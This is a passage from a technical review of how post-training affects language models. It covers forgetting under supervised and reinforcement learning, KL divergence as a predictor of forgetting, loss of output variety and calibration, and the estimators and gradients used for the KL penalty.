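Training language models to convergence takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy task. A small network first learned to label pictures of digits and of clothing. For digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could call an 8 a 0 or a 6. The team then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Across about 500 models and checkpoints per method, this forgetting plotted against forward KL fell on a single curve for all methods. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.71 for the language models, and the team attributes the weaker fit to noise in the estimates.

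Shenfeld and colleagues compared forward KL with other possible predictors on the toy task. Changes in the network's weights explained at most 58% of the variation, and changes in its internal activations at most 55%. Reverse KL explained 93%. They stress that forward KL was the best predictor, but the small gap is useful in practice because RLHF software already estimates reverse KL.

Their most direct test trained networks on the distribution of correct labels closest to the starting network's own. Suppose the starting network, given an 8, assigns a probability of 0.40 to the label 8, 0.05 to the label 0, 0.15 in total to the other even labels, and 0.40 to the odd labels. The closest distribution that is always right keeps the even labels in the same proportions and scales them up to a total of one. Its reverse KL from the starting network is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. A dataset that labels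 every even digit 0 is just as correct, but it lies ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, away. Networks trained on the closest correct labels forgot less than networks trained by reinforcement learning. On this task, then, the forgetting usually seen after supervised training came from labels far from the starting network's distribution, not from the supervised method itself. Nobody has repeated the test on a language model, where it would require a probability for every correct reply.

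### Runs that do not fit

Some later work relies on the rule. *GFT* (2026) uses average KL as a stand-in for forgetting, and *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relation in its proofs. Direct tests have given more mixed results.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (the IFEval benchmark), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, along with mathematics and two safety benchmarks. They too found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than SFT. For example, when the 8-billion-parameter Llama was trained on Countdown with SFT, it gained 25.5 points on the puzzles and lost an average of 36.4 on the other benchmarks. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points on the puzzles and lost nothing on the others.

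But the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27. Several runs contradict the rule outright:

| Model and training | Trained on | KL | Average loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on its own correct answers | MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on a larger model's answers | MMLU | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama 1B, SFT on a larger model's answers | IFEval | 61.1 | 26.2 |
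| Llama 1B, GRPO | Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 |

Much of the scatter comes from pooling the three training tasks. The 18 runs that Chen and colleagues list for their two smallest models give the reported correlation of 0.52 when pooled, but within each task the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval, 0.90 for MMLU and 0.90 for Countdown. KL adds up over a reply, so 70 nats on a long arithmetic puzzle may not mean the same as 70 nats on a short answer. These figures are rough because each task has only six runs, and they depend heavily on the contrast between SFT and GRPO, which always had the lowest KL and the least forgetting. Among the SFT runs alone, a higher KL often came with less forgetting.

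Other tests gave mixed results on whether larger KL comes with more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured per-token KL for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using only six runs for each combination of model and dataset. Larger KL came with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on a biomedical dataset. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no association between KL and old-task accuracy under GRPO, but a clear one under evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and favours those that score well.

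### Divergence on old prompts and on new ones

A model forgets an old task only if its answers to that task's prompts change. *RL's Razor* measures divergence on the new task because a general-purpose model has too many old tasks to list. This divergence is therefore only an indirect measure of how much the model's answers on old tasks have changed.

If the old model already gives each answer its correct probability, forgetting on the old task equals the forward KL divergence between the old and new models. The old model's prediction loss is the average of −log π_old over correct answers, and after further training the loss is the average of −log π_new over the same answers. The difference is the average of log(π_old/π_new), which is KL(π_old‖π_new) on the old task's prompts. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) states this identity.

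Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a related bound for task scores. If rewards on the old task span a range of width B, the average score changes by at most B√(KL/2), where KL is the total forward divergence on old prompts. The bound follows from applying Pinsker's inequality to rewards. A small divergence therefore guarantees little forgetting, but a large one may be harmless, for example if the model words its correct answers differently.

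No such guarantee holds for KL on new prompts. It predicts forgetting only to the extent that changes on the new task carry over to the old ones, which depends on the tasks, the data and the model. This could reconcile the two studies. Shenfeld and colleagues used the same pair of tasks throughout their toy experiment, so the carry-over probably varied little between runs, whereas Chen and colleagues changed the task, the model and the source of the answers. Imperfect carry-over would also explain why β = 2.0 did not restore InstructGPT's reading comprehension, since the penalty applied only to customers' prompts.

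If this is right, a limit on divergence protects old skills best when it applies to text from the old tasks. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) supports this for fine-tuning in general. Mixing in pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting, and limiting KL divergence on that data worked better than InstructGPT's method of next-token training on it. A developer without the original data can have the model generate similar text. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) found that open reasoning models had become worse at perception and at staying faithful to their sources, and it recommends replaying general data during reinforcement learning.

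### Why on-policy training stays close

The models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning stayed near their starting point without any penalty on divergence, because reinforcement learning is on-policy and can reinforce only replies that the policy has just written. SFT, by contrast, raises the probability of every reply in the dataset, however improbable it was under the starting model. In these experiments the policy wrote 64 replies to each prompt, so a reply with a probability of one in a million would almost never be among them.

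A reward of 1 or 0 makes the argument precise. Here p in the ln(1/p) rule is the policy's chance of answering correctly. By that rule, discarding the policy's wrong answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to it in reverse KL. Shenfeld and colleagues show that each step of a basic reinforcement learning algorithm moves the policy towards this filtered distribution. They prove that, under certain conditions, repeating the step leads to the always-correct policy nearest to the starting model. Neural networks do not generally meet these conditions, so for real models the theorem describes a tendency.

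Both teams tested whether on-policy data was responsible for the reduced forgetting. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four algorithms that differed in whether they used the policy's own replies and whether they also learned from wrong answers. Models trained with the two on-policy algorithms moved less from their starting point and forgot less, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and without a KL penalty. Gains and losses were similar either way, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. They also tried REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, which learned less than GRPO but forgot nearly as little in most cases.

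This result seems to contradict a common intuition about the two directions of KL, measured here against the ideal policy for the new task rather than the reference model. SFT minimises KL averaged over the ideal policy's replies, which should spread probability over everything worth keeping. Reinforcement learning minimises KL averaged over the policy's own replies, which should make the policy settle on one kind of reply and drop the rest. Chen and colleagues examined this using bell curves, with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. The intuition held when the policy had only one peak. After the policy learned the new task, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.70 under the reinforcement learning objective and by 0.64 under the SFT objective. When the policy started with two peaks, which is closer to a language model with many skills, reinforcement learning moved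 the second peak to the new task and left the first largely alone, while SFT drew probability away from the old peak and reduced the overlap by 0.12.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) similarly proves that if the old and new peaks are far apart, the reinforcement learning objective exerts only an exponentially small pull on an old peak that is already correct. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, however, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the policy's second peak had to move a long way to reach the new task. The ln(1/p) rule suggests the same for language models, because the less often the starting model solves a problem, the further away the nearest perfect policy is.

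*Retaining by Doing* reports a result that conflicts with the simplest version of this account. Chen and colleagues trained models by SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, which are samples from the nearest always-correct distribution. The toy experiment suggests that this should have preserved old skills very well, but the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on MMLU, and its KL was 39.3. This is probably because the dataset held at most five answers per prompt, and two passes over it taught the model those particular answers instead of the whole distribution. A lower learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the gains. When the answers were regenerated at the start of each pass, the models forgot little or nothing, and their accuracy was similar to or better than that of ordinary SFT. Training data can therefore come from a somewhat older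 version of the policy and still provide most of the benefit.

All of this evidence comes from verifiable rewards, and it may not carry over to RLHF. InstructGPT's PPO was also on-policy and had a KL penalty, but it scored below the SFT baseline on all three benchmarks in the table. Many different replies can pass a correctness check, so a policy can settle on the one closest to what the starting model would write. A learned reward model nearly always scores some other replies higher, so the policy can gain reward by continuing to change. Without a KL penalty, the policy trained by Ziegler and colleagues ended up repeating nonsense words, even though its training was entirely on-policy.

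### Losses from reinforcement learning itself

Forgetting less than SFT still leaves room for serious losses. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They suspected that earlier studies had used tasks the models already knew from pretraining. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, they report average accuracy on each task just after training on it, and again after the last task:

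| Method | Just after each task | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO (a variant of GRPO) | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |

Reinforcement learning also caused less forgetting than SFT here. The average score on eleven general benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 under GRPO and to 44.9 under SFT. Luo and colleagues say that the KL penalty hampers learning without reliably improving retention, because its effect on final accuracy was inconsistent across model sizes. At this size, though, the penalty reduced forgetting by 40% and new learning by less than one point. Their own method penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It ended at 67.3, with much lower KL on old prompts than GSPO.

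Losses also occur within a single kind of task. *ReSI-Math* (2026) describes a model that had learned several mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, one after another. Training the model again on the first problem raised its success rate there from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16, but its successes on a family of related problems fell from all 64 attempts to 23. The average over the full test fell only from 80.2 to 78.5, so a developer tracking that average alone could easily have missed the loss. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports that policies stop solving problems they had mastered even during ordinary training on one fixed set of prompts.

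Comparing results question by question can reveal losses that don't show in an average score. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that 6.1% to 16% of questions could go from right to wrong after SFT or reinforcement learning, even though overall scores improved. Some of this may be chance. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two single attempts will be right and then wrong in a quarter of cases, even with no training in between. Repeated attempts, like the 64 in *ReSI-Math*, are much better evidence of a real loss.

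Counting such changes at every stage would be the cleanest way to separate the losses caused by SFT from those caused by reinforcement learning. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon (2025) counted them across many models. SFT and reinforcement learning applied to base models caused low to moderate forgetting overall, alongside moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic. When either method was applied to models that already followed instructions, forgetting and gains were both small with little data and mixed with more data. Because these results group the two methods together, they do not show how much each contributes. Chen and colleagues tested the methods separately, but started both from the same model, whereas in RLHF reinforcement learning follows SFT.

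Later fine-tuning can undo what reinforcement learning achieved. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models for safety with GRPO and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL from the safety-trained model grew, and helpfulness dropped consistently at around 0.3 nats per token. Larger models lost less, but Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same trade-off between new and old skills in SFT models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether scale alone protects models.

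## Measurements of variety, style and confidence

A benchmark average measures how often a model is right. It can stay the same or even rise while the model's answers become more alike, its tone flattens, or its confidence stops matching its accuracy. Researchers detect such changes by looking at the whole distribution of replies, usually by sampling many replies to the same prompt before and after training.

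### How to measure variety

The simplest measure of variety counts the distinct runs of one to five words in a set of replies, with a correction for length. Embedding similarity better reflects differences in meaning. A separate network turns each reply into a vector, and the variety score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different replies, so sixteen near-copies score about 1 and sixteen unrelated replies score 16.

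Entropy, −Σ p log p, uses the model's own probabilities and is zero when the model always produces the same output. Training software usually tracks it per token. In "entropy collapse", the policy puts almost all its probability on one token at each step and rarely samples an alternative. Another measure, for problems with a known answer, is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k replies is correct. If a single reply is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

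*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety of next-token predictions from the variety of finished texts and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently, so a measure of one can't replace a measure of the other.

### A lost method

Suppose a problem has two correct methods, the reference model uses each half the time, and the policy ends up using only the first.

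| Measure | Reference model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 100% | 100% |
| Entropy over methods | 0.69 nats | 0 |
| Effective number of methods | 2 | 1 |
| Reverse KL from the reference | 0 | 0.69 nats |
| Forward KL from the reference | 0 | infinite |

If the supervised model uses two methods equally often and the trained policy uses only one, the reverse KL is 1 × ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats, the highest value that any split between the two methods can give. Runs often end at ten or twenty nats, so this change barely shows in the usual KL measurement. Yet the policy has lost all the variety in its choice of method, and because the reference split was even, the entropy lost is also 0.69 nats.

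A real network never gives a reply a probability of exactly zero, so forward KL would be finite. If the policy still used the second method once in a hundred replies, forward KL would be 1.61 nats and reverse KL would be 0.64. If it used that method once in a million replies, forward KL would be 6.2 nats and reverse KL would be 0.69.

Dropping a method can lower success on other problems when a model gets several attempts. Suppose one new problem can be solved only by the method the policy kept, and another only by the method it dropped. The reference model solves each problem in half its attempts, while the policy always solves the first and never solves the second. Both models average 50% success with one attempt per problem. With four attempts per problem, the reference model reaches 94% and the policy stays at 50%.

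Something similar happens in real models. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on mathematics with a verifiable reward until just before its score on a held-out competition began to fall. They continued training from that checkpoint, using it as the reference model, with β between 0.001 and 1, and measured both divergences after 100 steps. Raising β reduced reverse KL sharply but forward KL much less. With β up to 0.1, the competition score still eventually collapsed, and with β = 1 it stopped improving.

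This is one of the few studies of variety that measured divergence in both directions. But Huang, Wu and colleagues infer from the high forward KL that the policy had dropped useful methods, and forward KL also rises when a policy drops mistakes. An identity in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two. If the reference model is right with probability Z, forward KL is the sum of

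- the divergence between the two models' overall rates of right and wrong answers,
- Z times the forward KL among correct answers,
- (1 − Z) times the forward KL among wrong answers.

Suppose the reference model is right half the time and the policy is right 90% of the time, and both have the same mix of correct methods and the same mix of mistakes. Forward KL is then 0.51 nats, all from the first term, even though the policy has lost no methods. If the policy also shifts from an even split between two correct methods to a 99-to-1 split, the second term adds 0.81 nats, and only this part reflects a loss of valid methods.

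### Summaries before and after RLHF

The best-known measurements under human feedback are in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by PPO on a reward model, with β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike than the SFT summaries, in both phrases and embeddings. A third measure, which counts contradictions and entailments between summaries, showed no meaningful difference.

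They also compared summaries across posts, using one summary per post. The RLHF policy was only slightly less varied than the SFT model. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model kept about as much variety across posts as SFT, or more, so selection by the reward model cannot by itself explain the drop. In early tests on instruction following, they found no meaningful differences, which they attributed to using measures designed for short texts.

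The loss of variety came with better summaries. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against human-written ones, and the RLHF policy won more of these comparisons than the SFT model did, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which the training had not covered.

Kirk and colleagues tried β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 and found that higher penalties gave less varied summaries of each post, and generally worse ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if divergence from the SFT model caused the narrowing. It is also hard to reconcile with the formula for the ideal policy, which approaches the SFT model, including its variety, as β grows. The most likely explanation is that training did not reach the ideal policy. Because they plot the results against β and not against KL, the sweep does not show how far each policy had moved from the SFT model. The results are therefore evidence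 against using β to control variety in that set-up, but only weak evidence about the effect of divergence itself.

### Where a recent model lost its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested the released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The "Think" line writes out its reasoning before answering, and the "Instruct" line answers directly. A third group went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. The reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The table gives the change in embedding variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

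| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the variety was lost before reinforcement learning began. A monitor that measures divergence from the SFT model cannot detect that loss, because the divergence is still zero when the Think line has already lost 62% of its variety. Karouzos and colleagues link the loss to the training data, which for the Think line came from only two teacher models. They did not measure divergence at any stage.

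The averages hide sharp changes on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line. On story prompts, distinct phrases in the Think line rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which a developer who tracked only phrases would have recorded as an improvement. But embedding variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model was telling similar stories in more varied words.

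Some of the lost variety was among incorrect answers. When variety was measured among correct answers only, 83% of the drop remained on IFEval (a test of formatting instructions), 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on the programming test HumanEval.

Loss of variety matters when a user samples repeatedly. On GSM8K, every model solved 94% to 97% of the problems within 16 attempts, so pass@16 barely distinguished them. Voting for the most common of the 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. But gains also differed between two models that both scored about 49% on algebra problems in a single attempt. Voting added 15 points for the one with twice the variety among its correct answers and 7 points for the other.

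### Why reinforcement learning narrows the policy

With verifiable rewards, success in k attempts often falls while single-attempt accuracy rises, a pattern that Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call a central paradox of such training. One explanation lies in the target that the penalised reward defines. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two replies a and b under the ideal policy:

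π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β].

If two replies earn the same reward, they keep the proportions they had under the reference model, whether even or 99 to 1, however small β becomes. If the rewards differ, the ratio changes exponentially with the difference divided by β. With β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, a method that scores 0.1 lower than an equally common rival falls to about one reply in 150. A learned reward model nearly always scores two methods a little differently, so under human feedback the target distribution itself can make a good method rare.

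*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty "prevents mode collapse", in the sense that the ideal policy gives a nonzero probability to everything the reference model could write. Any nonzero probability satisfies the theorem, whether it is one in 150 or one in a billion.

An exact verifiable reward scores all correct methods equally, so the target policy should preserve an even split between them, yet runs trained with this reward also lose variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a reason. When the network cannot represent the ideal policy, training has to favor some compromise, and a small β gives accuracy almost all the weight in that choice. At β = 0.001, a policy that is right one percentage point more often scores better overall even if its KL divergence from the reference model is nearly ten nats higher. A narrow policy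 that repeats one reliable method can therefore easily score higher than a more varied one. This is a qualitative prediction about the objective, not a measurement of a particular run.

When two methods are both correct, every mixture of them earns the same reward, so without a KL penalty nothing in the training objective keeps the policy using both. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning.

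Experiments with verifiable rewards suggest that the divergence penalty works, but with lower accuracy. On planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety declined continuously without a penalty, and that a penalty preserved some of it but lowered training accuracy. In mathematics, *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a penalty coefficient of β = 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but left accuracy substantially below that of the paper's own method. Both results conflict with the sweep by Kirk and colleagues, which used a learned reward. They compare coefficients rather than measured distances, so they don't show how much divergence is too much.

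### Confidence

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy. For example, answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The usual test groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct.

GPT-4 is the standard example of damage to calibration. OpenAI's technical report compared the model before and after post-training, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recounts that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even where accuracy improved. Post-training covers several stages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone that of divergence from the supervised model.

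Theory gives good reason to expect the damage. Ordinary next-token training has its lowest loss when the model's probabilities match the data, but maximising reward provides no such incentive. Suppose that on a group of questions the model cannot tell apart, answer A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and the reference model gives them exactly those probabilities. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.1, the optimal policy answers A about 99% of the time, which raises accuracy only from 58% to nearly 70%. The divergence is just 0.32 nats, so a calibrated model can become badly overconfident while staying well within the usual limits.

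Later measurements mostly agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three models from one Mistral 7B line. The base and SFT models were fairly well calibrated, but the model trained further with DPO was significantly miscalibrated. Calibration therefore worsened during preference training, at least in this line, though the paper compares the models by training stage and not by KL. *Position* (2026) cites other studies in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning.

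On medical licensing questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers GPT-4 gave with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at similar confidence. Calibration can therefore differ between model generations by much more than a developer might expect from the before-and-after results. The chat format also contributes to miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models are overconfident when they assess their own answers, and that a change at inference time reduces the problem. Some of the measured miscalibration therefore depends on how the tester presents the answer, and a KL limit would not affect that part.

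### Does the penalty flatten tone?

If the penalty favours text that is probable under the reference model, it might also favour bland text. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* with human-preference training of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on Reddit posts and news articles. They scored the sentiment of each summary with a classifier and calculated the variance of the scores across the dataset, which falls as summaries become uniformly neutral.

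| Model | Sentiment variance | ROUGE-L (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.210 | 35.8 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 0.184 | 36.2 |
| PPO, β = 0.10 | 0.121 | 36.8 |
| PPO, β = 0.20 | 0.073 | 37.1 |

The trend is steep, though milder with DPO. When the team relaxed the penalty on emotional words alone, variance recovered from 0.121 to between 0.158 and 0.167, which points to the penalty as a cause. Three annotators who rated 50 pairs also found the RLHF summaries more neutral than the SFT ones.

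The evidence is still weak. Krasitskii and colleagues report neither KL values nor error bars. They describe the loss of variance as 30% to 40%, but the table gives 12%, 42% and 65%. They write that Finnish and Hungarian summaries suffered most, yet they report higher variance for both than for English, and without SFT figures by language the claim can't be checked. Their main claim, that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the suppression of emotional words, misreads their own numbers. The 82% is the share of the penalty's own effect that was negative. The corresponding share was 58% for the reward model and 75% for PPO's clipping, and these shares don't show how much each of the three contributed to the suppression.

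The larger difficulty is that a stronger pull towards the SFT model should bring variance back towards 0.210, but here it drove variance further away. The penalty favours probable text, which could produce blandness on its own, but the entropy bonus that comes with it should offset this. Kirk and colleagues saw the same unexpected trend in their sweep, also with PPO on Reddit summaries, so the effect may be real in practice even though the ideal policy would not show it. Measuring KL at each β would help show whether the more heavily penalised policies had stayed closer to the SFT model.

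## Tests of the measurement itself

Every divergence figure from a training run is an estimate, and most systems also compute the KL penalty from a similar estimate. A fault in the estimation can therefore make the reported divergence wrong, or push the policy in the wrong direction while the reported divergence looks right. Two runs with the same β may also have had different penalties, which is another reason for caution about sweeps that report only β.

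### Estimating a sum over every reply

Computing the exact KL divergence for 48-token summaries with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require summing about 10²²⁵ terms. A shortcut is unlikely, because the problem is provably hard even for some much simpler language models, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. Software therefore has to estimate the divergence using samples from the policy.

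Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that most RLHF libraries now follow, compared three estimators. With r = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), they are

- k1 = −ln r
- k2 = (ln r)²/2
- k3 = r − 1 − ln r.

In the two-reply example, the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy gives them 0.5 each:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Average over the policy's samples |
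|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| k1 | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| k3 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

k1 is the log ratio from the definition, so its average is the true divergence, but single values lie far apart. k2 is never negative and varies less, but its average is too high here. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Over the policy's own samples r averages exactly 1, so the addition leaves the average unchanged, and it is large when k1 is small, so it cancels part of the noise. Since ln r never exceeds r − 1, k3 is never negative either.

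Schulman tested k1, k2 and k3 on pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, while that of k2 and k3 was 1.42 times. Averaging samples to get within about 10% of the true value would take some 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. At 0.5 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was only slightly larger than that of k2 and k3 (2 times the true value against 1.7), and k2 was 25% too high on average. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

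As the same bell curves move further apart, k3 becomes noisier than k1 at about 0.63 nats. At 5 nats, k3 has a standard deviation of 148, compared with 3.2 for k1. The term r causes this noise because it is very large for replies that have high probability under the reference model but that the policy almost never writes.

Amini and colleagues saw this with a GPT-2 model that they had tuned to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 replies to each of 512 prompts and compared the estimates from one reply per prompt. k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Negative reviews, which were common before tuning and rare afterwards, produced the huge values of r. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's lower average to numerical instability. But k3 and k1 differ only by r − 1, so r must have averaged about 0.52 in their samples instead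 of 1, which could also happen if the samples missed the rarest replies by chance. The problem is milder in training software, which usually applies k3 to single tokens, where r is mostly close to 1, except for tokens that tuning has made very unlikely.

Their own estimator has the policy write a reply, computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, and adds up the results. The exact computation is easy because the sum at each position has only one term per token in the vocabulary. The estimate varies only because the preceding text is sampled, so for one-token replies it would be 0.51 every time. On the film reviews it gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and k1 would need roughly twice as many replies to be as precise. However, this estimator needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, while k1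 needs them only for the token the policy wrote.

### A good estimate with the wrong gradient

A penalty affects training only through its gradient, the direction in which it changes the policy's weights. PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward as a fixed score for each reply, so training makes replies with a high penalty less likely. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss and differentiates its formula directly.

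The average of a divergence estimator over the policy's samples depends on the policy in two ways, through the value computed for each reply and through how often the policy writes that reply. The correct gradient accounts for both. When the estimator is a term in the loss, differentiating it captures only the change in the values, because the software treats the sampled replies as fixed. Putting the estimator in the reward instead captures only the change in how often the policy writes each reply.

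For k1, the part from the numbers is useless. The formula is ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x), and the reference model's probability does not depend on the policy's weights, so it disappears on differentiation. What is left is the gradient of ln π(y|x), whose average is

Σ π(y|x) ∇ln π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one. A developer who puts k1 in the loss therefore adds noise and no restraint on average, whatever the value of β. In the reward, k1 gives the whole gradient, because the missing part is zero anyway.

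For the two-reply example, the table shows the average slope of each version of the penalty with respect to the probability of B. A positive slope pushes that probability down, and a negative slope pushes it up. The reference model writes B 10% of the time, so a correct penalty should lower the probability when it is 50% and raise it when it is 1%.

| Estimator and placement | Policy writes B 50% of the time | Policy writes B 1% of the time |
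|---|---|---|
| Correct slope | 2.20 | −2.40 |
| k1 in the reward | 2.20 | −2.40 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 2.20 | −2.40 |
| k3 in the loss | 1.60 | −9.09 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.60 | 6.69 |

k2, the estimator with the wrong average, has the right gradient in the loss, because differentiating (ln r)²/2 gives k1 times the gradient of ln π. Tang and Munos (2025) prove this in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, along with the result for k1.

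They also show that k3 in the loss follows the gradient of forward KL instead of reverse KL. Both divergences are zero when the policy equals the reference model, so k3 still restrains the policy, but it balances that restraint against the reward differently. In the earlier case where only B earns a reward, the best policy under reverse KL writes B 45% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.96% at β = 0.1. Under forward KL, the figures are 59% and 91%. In this case, k3 in the loss is therefore weaker than the intended penalty at β = 0.5 and stronger at β = 0.1.

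*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference through the factor that multiplies the gradient of ln π for each sample. The correct factor is ln(π/π_ref), while k3 in the loss gives 1 − π_ref/π. As a result, k3 restrains the policy too weakly on text it has come to overuse and much too strongly on text it has almost dropped. For a reply that the policy writes 100 times as often as the reference model, the correct factor is 4.6 and k3 gives 0.99. For one it writes a hundredth as often, the correct factor is −4.6 and k3 gives −99.

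k3 in the reward has a worse fault. Since k3 is never negative, it penalises a reply that the policy writes too rarely as well as one that it writes too often. The penalty makes the rare reply rarer still, which raises k3 further. k1 avoids this because it is negative for such replies and so acts as a bonus.

The two slopes for k3 add up to the correct slope in both columns, so a developer can repair k3 by using it in both the reward and the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another repair, a loss with the value of k3 but the gradient of k2.

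Most software that puts the penalty in the loss computes it token by token. Tang and Munos show that, for a whole reply, this gives only part of the gradient even when the estimator is right for each token. An early token affects the divergence at every later position because it changes the text on which the two models are compared, and a token-level loss leaves out that effect. Liu and colleagues treat a whole reply as a single action in their proofs, so their recommendation to use k2 in the loss as an exact equivalent of k1 in the reward does not carry over to a sum of separate token losses. With k1 in the reward, each token can be penalized for the divergence that follows it.

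### What happened in training

Tang and Munos first checked the theory on an artificial problem with 100 possible replies, where they could compute the true gradient. They started the policy away from the reference model and trained it only to reduce the divergence. When they used k1 in the loss, the divergence grew, probably through random drift. When they used k3, it fell, but more slowly than with the correct gradient.

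Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with a reward for matching the known answer. Using the k1 estimator in the loss gave the least reward for a given KL divergence. Using k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient gave similar curves of reward against KL. They suggest that forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the policy stays this close to the reference model.

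The difference became clear when the KL divergence between the two models was large at the start. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by reducing this divergence, measured on the smaller model's own text. Using k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. The correct token-level gradient was more effective, and the full gradient for whole replies reduced the divergence faster still.

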